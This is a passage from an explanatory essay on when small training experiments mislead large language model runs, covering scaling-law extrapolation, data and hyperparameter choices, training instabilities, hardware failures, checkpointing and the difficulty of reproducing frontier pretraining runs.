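| Khatri and colleagues, smaller model | Pass rate in reinforcement learning | 2 times | Close |
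| Khatri and colleagues, larger model | Pass rate in reinforcement learning | 2.8 times | Close |

The reinforcement-learning forecasts extrapolate much less far than the others. They also predict a longer run of the same model on the same data, so they don't show how a recipe that works on a small model would perform on a larger one.

Reinforcement learning runs have grown much larger since the 2025 study. Reflection AI trained Beam on 10,500 chips for four weeks, or about 7 million GPU-hours, which is 70 times the longest run in that study. Beam was still improving with no sign of a plateau, so its ceiling is hard to estimate because the curve hasn't started to flatten.

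### Deciding whether to commit

Even a carefully fitted curve may not settle which method to use. Lourie and colleagues tried their approach on the question of where to put a model's normalization layers, which keep its internal signals in a stable range. Researchers had once taken nearly three years to resolve this question. The team trained models with 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using about as much compute in total as 4.6 training runs of a one-billion-parameter model. Placing the layers before each main operation ("pre-norm") worked better than placing them after it ("post-norm") across the sizes they tested.

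When they extended the curves much further, which design won depended on what they assumed about E, the irreducible loss. Post-norm eventually won if each design had its own E, but pre-norm stayed ahead if the two shared one. E is hard to estimate from small models, and estimates varied widely even between repeated samples of the same experiment. Lourie and colleagues favoured pre-norm because it did better at sizes close to those they had tested and was easier to tune at every size.

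The researchers could compare the two designs by loss because both were trained on the same text. Models trained on the same text tend to have equal abilities when their losses are equal. This isn't true when the text differs, so a lab can't choose between datasets by loss alone and has to rely on benchmark scores, which are less predictable.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow when researchers extrapolate to much larger runs. Such forecasts guide decisions that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

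A lab therefore has to weigh the likely gain against the chance that the forecast is wrong. Suppose a change has a multiplier of 1.2 on the ladder, but the team sees a one-in-four chance that at full size it will make the run only as good as a baseline with 0.6 times the compute. The average multiplier is then 0.75 × 1.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 1.05, which is hardly worth the risk. If a confirmation run using 1% of the large run's compute would reliably reveal the problem, the lab could go back to the baseline in the bad case. The average would then rise to about 1.14, after accounting for the compute used by the extra run.

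Someone who reproduces Marin's forecast today can stop when their curve gives the published number. Marin's researchers had to decide whether small runs and a fitted curve alone justified a run of 10²³ operations. Agents in PaperBench and RECLAIM never have to make a decision like this.

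## When do small experiments give the wrong answer for large runs?

Small experiments give the wrong answer when a factor that affects the result changes with size. A new method may help small models more than large ones, or the small runs may have a flaw that would hardly matter in a large run. Someone who repeats a published experiment at its original size avoids this problem, but a lab faces it whenever it uses small runs to predict the result of a large one.

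### When the better method depends on size

Suppose a lab tests a variant of its training method with 10²⁰ operations, and the variant's reducible loss is 5% lower than the baseline's. However, the baseline improves faster as compute grows, with a scaling exponent b of 0.050 against the variant's 0.045. If both have the same irreducible loss, the variant's reducible loss divided by the baseline's is

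$$R(C) = 0.95\left(\frac{C}{10^{20}}\right)^{0.005}$$

The curves cross where R equals 1, at about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Training compute | Variant's reducible loss, compared with the baseline's | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 7.2% lower | 4.4 |
| 10²⁰ | 5.0% lower | 2.8 |
| 10²² | 2.8% lower | 1.8 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.5% lower | 1.1 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.8% higher | 0.7 |

In a run of 10²⁶ operations, the variant would only match a baseline run with 70% of the compute. If the lab had assumed that the 5% lead would last, it would have expected the variant to match a baseline run with 2.8 times the compute.

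The difference between the two exponents is hard to detect in small runs. Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, R rises by only 2.3%. If the baseline's reducible loss is 1.0 at 10²⁰, the variant in this example is 0.090 ahead at 10¹⁸, compared with 0.063 if the exponents were equal. The lab would have to notice that difference of 0.027 in the loss of its smallest models, which Lourie and colleagues found are also the hardest to tune. Slightly bad settings could hide the difference if they were used for the small variant, or create a false one if they were used for the small baseline.

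*Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports a case where model size changed how many times a limited dataset should be repeated during training. On text derived from Wikipedia, a 35-million-parameter model did better with 36 repetitions than with 24, but at 80 million parameters, 24 repetitions gave the lower loss, by 0.139. This is probably because larger models memorise repeated text more easily. Measuring the smaller model more precisely would not have revealed the reversal, which depends on how much each option's loss changes with model size.

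### How often small models pick the right data

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often small models lead to the wrong choice of training text. They trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds. They compared every pair of datasets by average score on ten multiple-choice tests. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that scored higher with 150-million-parameter models also scored higher with billion-parameter models.

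Guessing would be right half the time, so 80% is useful but far from safe. About 60 of the 300 pairs came out wrong, even though the larger models used only about 44 times as much compute, and labs often extrapolate much further. But many of the 60 errors may have mattered little, because they probably involved datasets of nearly equal quality. For some datasets, the scores of identical billion-parameter runs had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points, so Magnusson and colleagues could not easily tell real reversals in ranking from noise.

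Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law, and none led to better decisions than ranking the candidates at a single size with the same compute. A scaling law should in principle do better, because it can predict that one candidate will overtake another at a larger size. Errors in the fitted curves probably cancelled out this advantage.

The learning rate can also change which dataset looks best. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained 125-million-parameter models on a web dataset and on a version of it with more duplicate text removed. The original dataset gave better results at one learning rate, but the version with less duplication gave better results at a slightly higher one. Practitioners commonly use both rates.

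Wang and colleagues explain this with a single training step. If η is the learning rate, the step lowers the loss on test text by roughly

$$\eta p - \eta^2 q$$

where p measures how well the training text points the model in a direction that helps on the test text, and q is a penalty for overshooting. In an invented example, dataset A has p = 10 and q = 40, and dataset B has p = 8 and q = 10. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.096 and B by 0.079. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.6 and B by 0.7.

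A lab will tune the large model for whichever dataset it chooses, so it wants to know which dataset is best after tuning. Testing every dataset at many learning rates would answer that but take many more runs. To avoid those extra runs, Wang and colleagues suggest training the small models at a learning rate about 30 times lower than usual, where the penalty hardly matters. They tested this on 23 datasets, and the small models' ranking of the datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from separately tuned billion-parameter models (1 would mean the same order). They did not test larger models, so the study doesn't show whether the method works at frontier scale.

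### Why two famous scaling laws disagreed

The best-known failure of small experiments concerned how large a model should be. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and his colleagues found that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73. By that rule, a lab with 100 times the compute would train a model 29 times as large on only 3.5 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5, which means the lab should train a model about 10 times as large on about 10 times as much text.

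By then, OpenAI had used Kaplan's law to help choose the size of GPT-3, and several other developers had followed it. Hoffmann's team used its own law to train a model called Chinchilla, which outperformed larger models trained with a similar amount of compute.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) used more than 900 training runs to reproduce Kaplan's result and then correct the method step by step. Their starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because they reproduced Kaplan's raw result of 0.88, before his team corrected it for batch size (the amount of text in each training step).

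| Change to the method | Exponent | Growth of the best model with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's method) | 0.835 | 47 times |
| Count the output layer's computation | 0.706 | 26 times |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.602 | 16 times |
| Lower the learning rate over the course of each run | 0.571 | 14 times |
| Tune the learning rate, batch size and one other optimiser setting for each size, but keep the learning rate constant after warmup | 0.497 | 10 times |

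Kaplan's team always used 3,000 steps of warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate gradually rises. For the smallest models, that was longer than the whole run should have been. The team also left the output layer out of its count of computation, which missed about 10% of the total in the larger models but about 90% in the smallest. Correcting the way Kaplan's runs lowered the learning rate, which Hoffmann's team had blamed, changed the exponent very little.

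The other mistakes changed the exponent a lot because they hurt small models much more than large ones. When Porian and colleagues fixed the warmup and tuned the settings, the loss fell substantially in small runs but only slightly in large ones. An error that raised the loss equally at every size would not have changed the best model size.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) give a simpler explanation. Kaplan's team did not count the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into numbers and make up a large share of a small model. Pearce and Song trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Porian's team weighs the causes differently, but both teams agree that choices that hardly matter in large models distorted the results from small ones.

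### An error in the second law

Hoffmann's team had made a mistake too. One of their three methods for estimating their law was to fit the loss formula directly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 data points from the positions and colours of the dots in a chart from Hoffmann's paper, refitted the formula and got a clearly different answer.

The original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, and the smaller number made it seem that the fit could hardly improve. The published formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann's team had used 20 for Chinchilla, in line with their other two methods, and the corrected fit also gives about 20. The reported margin of error was also too narrow, since it would have required about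 600,000 training runs and the team had probably done fewer than 500.

The two fits are hard to tell apart at small sizes. For a model of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both predict a loss of 2.53, differing by less than 0.001. For a run of Llama 3's size, the original fit predicts 1.81 and the corrected fit predicts 1.89. Most of that difference comes from the irreducible loss, which is hard to estimate precisely from small runs.

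*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much the results change when the analysis changes, and confirmed the main advice that model size and training text should grow together. Hoffmann's team was partly protected because the bug affected only one of its three methods.

### Problems that appear only in large models

A scaling law's predictions hold only if the large run trains normally, but some settings that seem harmless in small models make larger ones fail to train. One such failure occurs in attention, which gives each earlier token a raw score and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. With two tokens, a score difference of 1 gives weights of about 73% and 27%, while a difference of 10 gives one token more than 99.99%. When scores grow very large, nearly all the weight goes to a single token and training breaks down. Researchers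 ran into this in an image model with 22 billion parameters.

Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* that raising the learning rate in small models can cause a failure seen in large ones. In a model with only 2.4 million parameters, it also caused another failure, in which the model's raw output scores drift to very negative values. The remedies that engineers had used in large models also worked in the small ones, so a lab can test such remedies with little compute.

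They also predicted a failure. Every run in which the largest attention score exceeded 10,000 had failed. They fitted a curve to the scores of smaller models and predicted that a model with 4.8 billion parameters would pass that limit at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained the model without the remedy, it failed, and its largest score was close to the forecast.

A default setting that people leave unchanged can cause problems in larger runs. The optimiser Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, the signal it uses to adjust a parameter. It adds a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. For a steady gradient of size g, this makes the update g/(g + 10⁻⁸) of its intended size. That is 99% when g is 10⁻⁶, but only 50% when g is 10⁻⁸ and 9% when it is 10⁻⁹. Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients get smaller as models grow, so the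 constant can start to hold back learning. Reducing it to 10⁻¹⁵ improved a 4.8-billion-parameter model that they trained at a very high learning rate.

This approach works best when researchers already know which quantity to watch. Wortsman's team learned from seeing other runs fail that a score of 10,000 was dangerous. The study also covers only failures that develop slowly, not sudden jumps in the loss.

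Lourie and colleagues found that larger models are easier to tune, while Wortsman and colleagues found that they are more sensitive to the learning rate. Both can be true, because a large model can have many good settings and still fail badly outside them. Lourie's team counted how many random combinations of settings came close to the best, whereas Wortsman's team averaged the harm over a fixed range of learning rates that included very high ones.

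### When a lower loss does not mean a better score

A lab can predict the loss correctly and still be wrong about what the model will be able to do. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) had scores that improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Scores on the other tasks were noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or got worse at some point.

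The choice of text used to measure loss could even reverse a comparison between training datasets. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, by how well models trained on them answered questions about a conversation. With the same models and answers, those trained on RedPajama scored better for a given loss on web text, but those trained on C4 scored better for a given loss on program code.

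Some of the irregular tasks might look more regular in a better experiment. On a test of yes-or-no questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in another set with a wider range of losses. On a test of common sense, scores rose steadily in one study but went up and down in another, which used fewer answer choices. The 39% is therefore a result for one collection of models and tasks, not a general rate of failure. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also notes that averages over many tasks are smoother than results on individual tasks.

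Researchers can often learn more from small models by changing what they measure. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) recommends predicting the loss on each task instead of the accuracy. Magnusson and colleagues tried a similar change on two programming tests that were too hard for their small models. Ranking datasets by how many problems the models solved was little better than chance, but ranking them by the probability the models assigned to correct answers picked the right dataset about 80% of the time. The same change did not help on two mathematics tests.

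*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fitted formula with a small neural network that also uses the losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the network predicted accuracy 44% better than the usual S-shaped curve. But it has to learn from existing models, so it may not help much with a new kind of model.

### Improvements that need scale

In the crossing example, the lab wrongly accepts a change, but it can also wrongly reject one. Suppose another variant has 5% more reducible loss than the baseline at 10²⁰ operations but a larger exponent, 0.055. It would overtake the baseline at about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, and at 10²⁶ the baseline would need 1.5 times the compute to match it. A lab that ran only the small test would reject the variant and not discover the mistake.

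Small experiments may have understated the benefit of the most important change in the history of language models, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, because that benefit grew with scale. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Almost all current language models are Transformers, which are built around attention. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both types. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By extrapolation, they estimate that at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, the scale of a typical notable model in 2023, switching to an early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

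The earlier paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and found that changes in scaling exponents contributed very little. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a gain of less than 100 times in small models, but about 3,360 times at the 2023 scale. At that scale, the switch to Transformers and the move from Kaplan's advice to Hoffmann's, which contributes a factor of 3.7, together give a gain of about 1,300 times. The many smaller improvements they reviewed multiply that by only 2.6.

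Those smaller improvements also overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separately measured gains, including the one from Transformers, the product was 21.7. When they tested the changes together, the gain was 7.9. A lab that multiplies the gains from separate ablations could expect nearly three times the improvement it would actually get.

A single change can look like a steady supply of new ideas if its benefit grows with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if people keep comparing larger and larger Transformers with an old LSTM, the measured advantage rises every year even if nobody invents anything.

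These estimates are somewhat uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues themselves relied on small experiments. Their largest Transformers had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model of that size takes about 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates by a factor of roughly 100,000. They also acknowledge that better tuning might improve how LSTMs scale. But their main conclusion held when they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress they could explain.

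They also ran no experiments on training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the gains may come from better data, but agrees that a handful of scale-dependent changes may explain much of the rest. It also notes that different statistical assumptions can change some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), compared improvements in open models from GPT-2 to OLMo 2 with improvements in open datasets over a similar period. The dataset improvements contributed more, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

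*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the evidence that past gains depended on scale but questions what it means for the future. Labs were increasing their compute rapidly, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that work well in large models. If compute had stayed fixed, they might have found more methods that help small ones. This can't be tested against the historical record, because compute kept growing.

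### Why labs still rely on small runs

Despite these failures, several published forecasts from small runs have been very accurate, including Marin's. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites another team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. Published forecasts probably give too favourable a picture, because labs have little reason to publicise failed ones. But labs rely on small runs to develop better models, and they could hardly have improved their models so quickly if those runs were usually misleading.

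Several of the failures also have known remedies, such as tuning small models properly and training them at high learning rates to provoke instabilities. But as *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* points out, researchers still need at least some larger runs to confirm that a result will carry over.

A run of intermediate size would reveal the problem in the first example if the lab compared the size of the variant's lead with the forecast. At 10²³ operations, the lead would be 1.7% rather than the 5% forecast from equal exponents. If the lab checked only whether the variant was still ahead, it would approve the change and lose the equivalent of 30% of its compute in the large run. The check would take 0.1% of the large run's compute for each version.

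Intermediate runs are much less help in finding good ideas that fail the small test, because labs normally reserve these runs for ideas that pass. Even if the lab ran the variant in the second example at 10²³ operations, the variant would still be 1.4% behind, and the lab would have to notice that the gap had narrowed from 5% at 10²⁰. One run at 10²³ takes as much compute as 1,000 runs at 10²⁰, so a lab can retest only a few of the ideas it has rejected, and someone has to judge which ones to retest.

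## What changes when a training run fills a cluster?

Once a lab has chosen a recipe, it has to train the model on thousands of chips at once, often for months. Reproduction tests cover little of this work. PaperBench, for example, left out every paper that needs training across several machines.

Llama 3's largest model shows why a lab needs so many chips. Its 405 billion parameters take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. According to Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, the optimiser Adam needs about six times as much memory again, which brings the total to about 5.7 terabytes. An NVIDIA H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the parameters and optimiser data alone would fill 71 chips. Finishing the run in a reasonable time takes far more. At the rate Meta achieved, a single H100 would need about 3,000 years for the run's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, while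 16,384 of them could finish in about 66 days.

### Dividing the work among chips

Suppose engineers want to train a model with four layers on eight chips, using eight documents in each step.

Data parallelism splits the documents between groups of chips. For example, two groups of four chips each hold a complete copy of the model. Each group processes four documents and computes a gradient for every parameter. If a parameter's gradient is 0.4 in one group and 0.2 in the other, both use the average, 0.3, so the two copies stay identical.

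Pipeline parallelism splits the model's layers between chips. Within each group, one pair of chips holds layers 1 and 2, and the other pair holds layers 3 and 4. The first pair processes a document, passes its results to the second pair and starts the next document. Four documents take five time slots. The second pair is idle in the first slot and the first pair is idle in the last, so each pair works in four slots out of five. If the layers were split into 16 stages instead of two, each stage would work in 4 slots out of 19 for the same four documents.

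Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside a layer. If a layer takes the inputs 1 and 2 and produces two outputs, one chip of the pair might compute 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5 while the other computes 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. The chips then have to exchange these results before the next layer can start. In this example, each chip stores only a quarter of the model.

Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, such as Kimi K2. Each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. If a layer had four experts, each chip of the pair could hold two. The chips send each token to wherever its experts are. If most tokens go to the same expert, the chip holding that expert falls behind and the other chip has to wait.

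The best combination of parallelism methods depends on the network, because chips in the same server can exchange data much faster than chips in different buildings. Tensor parallelism requires exchanges inside every layer, so engineers usually keep it within one server. Meta used data, pipeline and tensor parallelism for Llama 3, along with another method that splits long texts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six open models (unrelated to Kimi K2) from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The institute did not use pipeline parallelism because the time chips spent idle would have outweighed the memory savings.

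### Slow code and wrong answers

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, it is

$$U = \frac{6ND}{n \times F \times t}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, n the number of chips, F the peak speed of one chip and t the training time. Meta achieved 38% to 43% with Llama 3. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41% when the run grew from about 8,000 chips to 16,000, because each group of chips had less text to process per step. That means each chip did about 5% less useful work.

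Code that runs well on eight chips can be slow on 10,000 because all the chips have to wait for the slowest one. If each chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being slow in a given step, about 0.08% of steps will be slow on eight chips and 63% on 10,000. The cause may have nothing to do with the code. Llama 3's training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

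Arithmetic can also go wrong at scale. A common 16-bit number format, bfloat16, has only eight binary digits of precision, so 256 + 1 comes out as 256. A program that adds gradients of 1 in bfloat16, one chip after another, will correctly get 8 from eight chips, but with 10,000 chips the total will get stuck at 256. Meta used 32-bit numbers for these sums. It also found several numerical errors by comparing the loss under different ways of dividing the work.

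Other bugs stop the run. In *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts*, Liu, Wu and Thakore (2026) explain that all chips must take part in the same exchanges in the same order. If an unusual document makes one chip skip an exchange, the others wait until a timer ends the job. If one document in a million has this effect and each chip reads one document per step, eight chips will run for 125,000 steps on average before they hit the bug, and 10,000 chips for only 100. The error message shows where the job got stuck, which is often far from the faulty code.

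### How often a large run stops

Meta published a log of 54 days of Llama 3's pretraining on 16,384 chips. It lists 47 planned interruptions and 419 unexpected ones. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, GPU memory 72, software bugs 54, and network switches or cables 35. Meta attributes about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

Over the 54 days, the run failed unexpectedly about every 3.1 hours. That is one failure for every 50,700 hours, or nearly six years, of work by a single chip. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would fail about every 30 minutes, and a run on eight chips about every 260 days. An agent that uses one chip for 12 hours, as in PaperBench, would have such a failure about once in 4,200 attempts.

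Real failure rates can differ from these estimates by several times. *TrainMover* (2024) cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips at Meta, where Llama 3's rate would give about 49 hours. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a failure every 18 minutes at that scale, also at Meta. Network faults alone could account for much of that rate. *MCCL* (2026) estimates that a job on 100,000 chips would have its first failure within half an hour even if every network link lasted five years on average.

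### How often to save

After a failure, the run goes back to its last checkpoint and repeats everything since then. Saving more often means less work to repeat, but each save takes time. If a save takes s seconds, the run saves every T seconds, and failures are M seconds apart on average, the share of time lost is about

$$\frac{s}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two saves. The total is smallest when

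$$T = \sqrt{2sM}$$

With a 30-second save, this gives:

| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval between saves | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 264 days | 10 hours | 0.2% |
| 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 14 minutes | 7% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 18% |

If training paused for only one second per save, the best interval on 16,384 chips would be two and a half minutes, and the share of time lost would fall to 1.3%. Wan and colleagues report that runs commonly save every 30 minutes or every 100 steps. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, saves after every step by copying the model to the memory of other machines while training continues. This slows training by less than 0.9%.

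The table leaves out restart time. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting 100,000 chips took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes of useful training, or 44% of the time. They changed the system so that a failure stops only one of the groups of chips that hold a copy of the model. The other groups keep training while that one recovers, which raises the useful share to 80%.

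Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports hardware interruptions several times an hour in a run across multiple data centres. After a local failure, the system continues with fewer chips and loses tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more. The chips spent 93.4% of the time computing. ByteDance reports that one job on 9,600 chips spent 97% of three months on productive training.

### Wrong results without an error message

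Some hardware faults produce a wrong number without crashing the program. This is called silent data corruption, and it is harder to notice than a crash. Because the chips combine their gradients, one wrong value can reach every copy of the model in one step.

In its first *Gemini* report (2023), Google said it expected silent data corruption, in which hardware produces wrong results without reporting an error, to affect its largest training runs every week or two. Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to it, or one every nine days, counting only the cases that someone noticed.

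In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on faulty machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service. Most of the errors were small, but the models could still end up with different parameters from those trained on healthy machines, and in some cases the loss jumped. The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect, since *TrainSDC* (2026) finds that some large errors fade as training goes on while others do lasting damage.

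Finding the faulty machine can take a long time. In a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 chips, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption to seven machines, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. *SCOUT* (2026) notes that some chips fail only on particular inputs, so ordinary hardware tests may miss these faults.

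The usual way to catch such a fault is to repeat a calculation and compare the answers. Google repeated about 0.25% of Gemini 2.5's training steps because something looked suspicious, and 6% of those repeats, or about one training step in 6,700, revealed a real hardware error. The repeats add little compute, and Google now finds the faulty chip within minutes instead of hours. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) propose a check that needs less compute because it repeats the latest step only when a parameter update looks harmful. They tested it on models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, so its value at frontier scale remains unknown.

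ByteDance locates stubborn faults by testing groups of machines. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. Engineers first run a smaller version of the job on six groups of four neighbouring machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 gives a wrong result. They then regroup the machines by taking every sixth one, and the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both groups. The method works if a single machine is at fault, which Wan and colleagues say is typical.

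### Loss spikes and the OPT-175B logbook

A loss spike is a sudden jump in the training loss. It may disappear within a few steps, or the model may lose much of what it has learned. Faulty hardware, unusual text, a high learning rate or a bug can cause one. Engineers have to choose how to respond before they know the cause, while thousands of chips are running.

The best-known public record of such decisions is the logbook of OPT-175B, a model about the size of GPT-3 that Meta trained on 992 chips over two months. Meta announced the release of the full logbook in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and probably more than 70 automatic ones. That is about one failure every 14 hours, nearly four times Llama 3's rate per chip. Glenn Lockwood calculates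 from the logbook that the job ran only 52% to 59% of the time.

The OPT-175B team made a series of changes during training that nobody could have planned in advance. When the loss rose and did not recover, they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint, choosing one from which the signals in the model's last layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. They also tried a simpler optimiser, but changed back when learning stalled, and they installed a newer version of the training software in the middle of the run.

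### Rolling back, skipping data or carrying on

K2-Horizon's much more recent records describe a program that checked the 375-billion-parameter model's loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run from a recent checkpoint if the loss had stayed too high. In one spike, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The run resumed from an earlier checkpoint and passed the same point without trouble.

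Another spike was harder to get past. Near step 199,555 the loss jumped to about 18, and the run went back to step 199,500. Of the next six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there. Engineers then rolled back to step 196,000, and training passed the point normally. New spikes soon appeared near step 200,520. The run resumed from the same checkpoint more than 40 times before a slightly deeper rollback solved the problem. The state of the model at the checkpoint was probably part of the cause, since a fault in the text alone should have caused another spike after the deeper rollback too.

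Deep rollbacks discard a lot of compute. The deepest one for this model went back 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens. Those steps had taken roughly 2 × 10²² operations, about 11 times as many as Hugging Face's whole attention ablation.

Carrying on through a spike can lose fewer steps than going back to the latest checkpoint. Half of the spikes in the first phase of the run lasted four steps or fewer, and dozens remain in the history of the finished model. Suppose that going back loses 125 steps on average, and that carrying on has a 2% chance of damage that will take 5,000 steps to undo. Carrying on then loses 100 steps on average, which is slightly better. If the chance is 5%, it loses 250 steps on average, and going back is better. Engineers have to estimate that chance from what they have seen earlier in the run.

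Skipping data makes sense when the text caused the spike. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early spikes to text with very little variety, such as a sequence that repeats one token throughout. Wan and colleagues list skipping bad batches and changing hyperparameters among the reasons for manual restarts at ByteDance.

Developers can also change the training method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that rollbacks did not keep loss spikes from returning. DeepSeek's system now responds to a spike with a short rollback, then temporarily changes how it updates the router that assigns tokens to experts. Kimi K2's developers dealt with exploding attention scores by shrinking the weights that produce them whenever the highest score passed a limit. If the limit were 100 and the highest score 400, the rule would cut the scores to a quarter, for example by halving both weight matrices. *Kimi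 K2* (Bai et al., 2025) reports no loss spikes at any point in pretraining, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports only one in its entire run, so frequent spikes are not inevitable in large models.

Small runs are a poor guide to how stable a large one will be. The K2-Horizon team scaled the hyperparameters of four of its models together, and their loss curves had almost the same shape. But the number of rollbacks did not follow model size:

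| Parameters | Steps | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 600,000 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7 billion | 1,100,000 | 1 | 453 |
| 7 billion | 1,100,000 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32 billion | 1,100,000 | 13 | 2,747 |
| 36 billion (mixture of experts) | 1,100,000 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375 billion (mixture of experts) | 450,000 | 40 | 4,217 |

The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters were trained on the same text in the same order, so a difference in data cannot explain why the smaller one needed more than three times as many rollbacks. A lab can forecast a run's loss accurately without knowing how much trouble its engineers will have during it.

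### Why a large run is hard to repeat

Llama 3's main training run would take about 26 million hours of H100 time, or roughly $50 million assuming $2 an hour. That is 270,000 times the largest budget for a paper in RECLAIM. A lab with that much to spend would normally rather train a better model than retrain an old one.

Anyone repeating Meta's training run would also have to repeat the decisions Meta made during it. Partway through, Meta added more non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages, and reduced the share of text it had come to see as low quality. Engineers also change the code during training. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for changes to code or data over three months at ByteDance, about 17% of all incidents. Some of these changes fix problems that small tests had missed.

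Repeating the run exactly is nearly impossible, even with the same code and text. Computers round numbers, so adding up gradients in a different order gives slightly different totals. Under Meta's new recovery method, the amount of text in each training step also depends on which chips are working then. Engineers can make a calculation give the same result every time, but they have to switch off some of the software that makes it fast.

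Without a second run, it is also hard to tell whether a change made during training helped. *K2-Horizon* changed the largest model's mix of text after 210,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 before the change and 1.10 just after it, then fell to 0.98 by the end. These numbers cannot show whether the new mix was better, because the loss depends on the text. A fair test would have continued training on the old mix from the same checkpoint and compared the two models on the same tasks. Doing that for the full second phase would have raised pretraining compute by about half.

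Shorter comparisons are often possible. After a code change that should not affect the results, ByteDance's engineers sometimes rerun several earlier steps and check that the new loss values match the old ones exactly. Like rerunning a baseline, this catches accidental damage but cannot test whether a change improves the results.

Even tests of the infrastructure can be too expensive to repeat. Salpekar and colleagues could not afford to repeat their measurements of restart time at full scale, although the duration of some steps varied a lot. They trained on 256 chips and extrapolated from the results to judge whether their recovery method harms the model.

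### What agents already do

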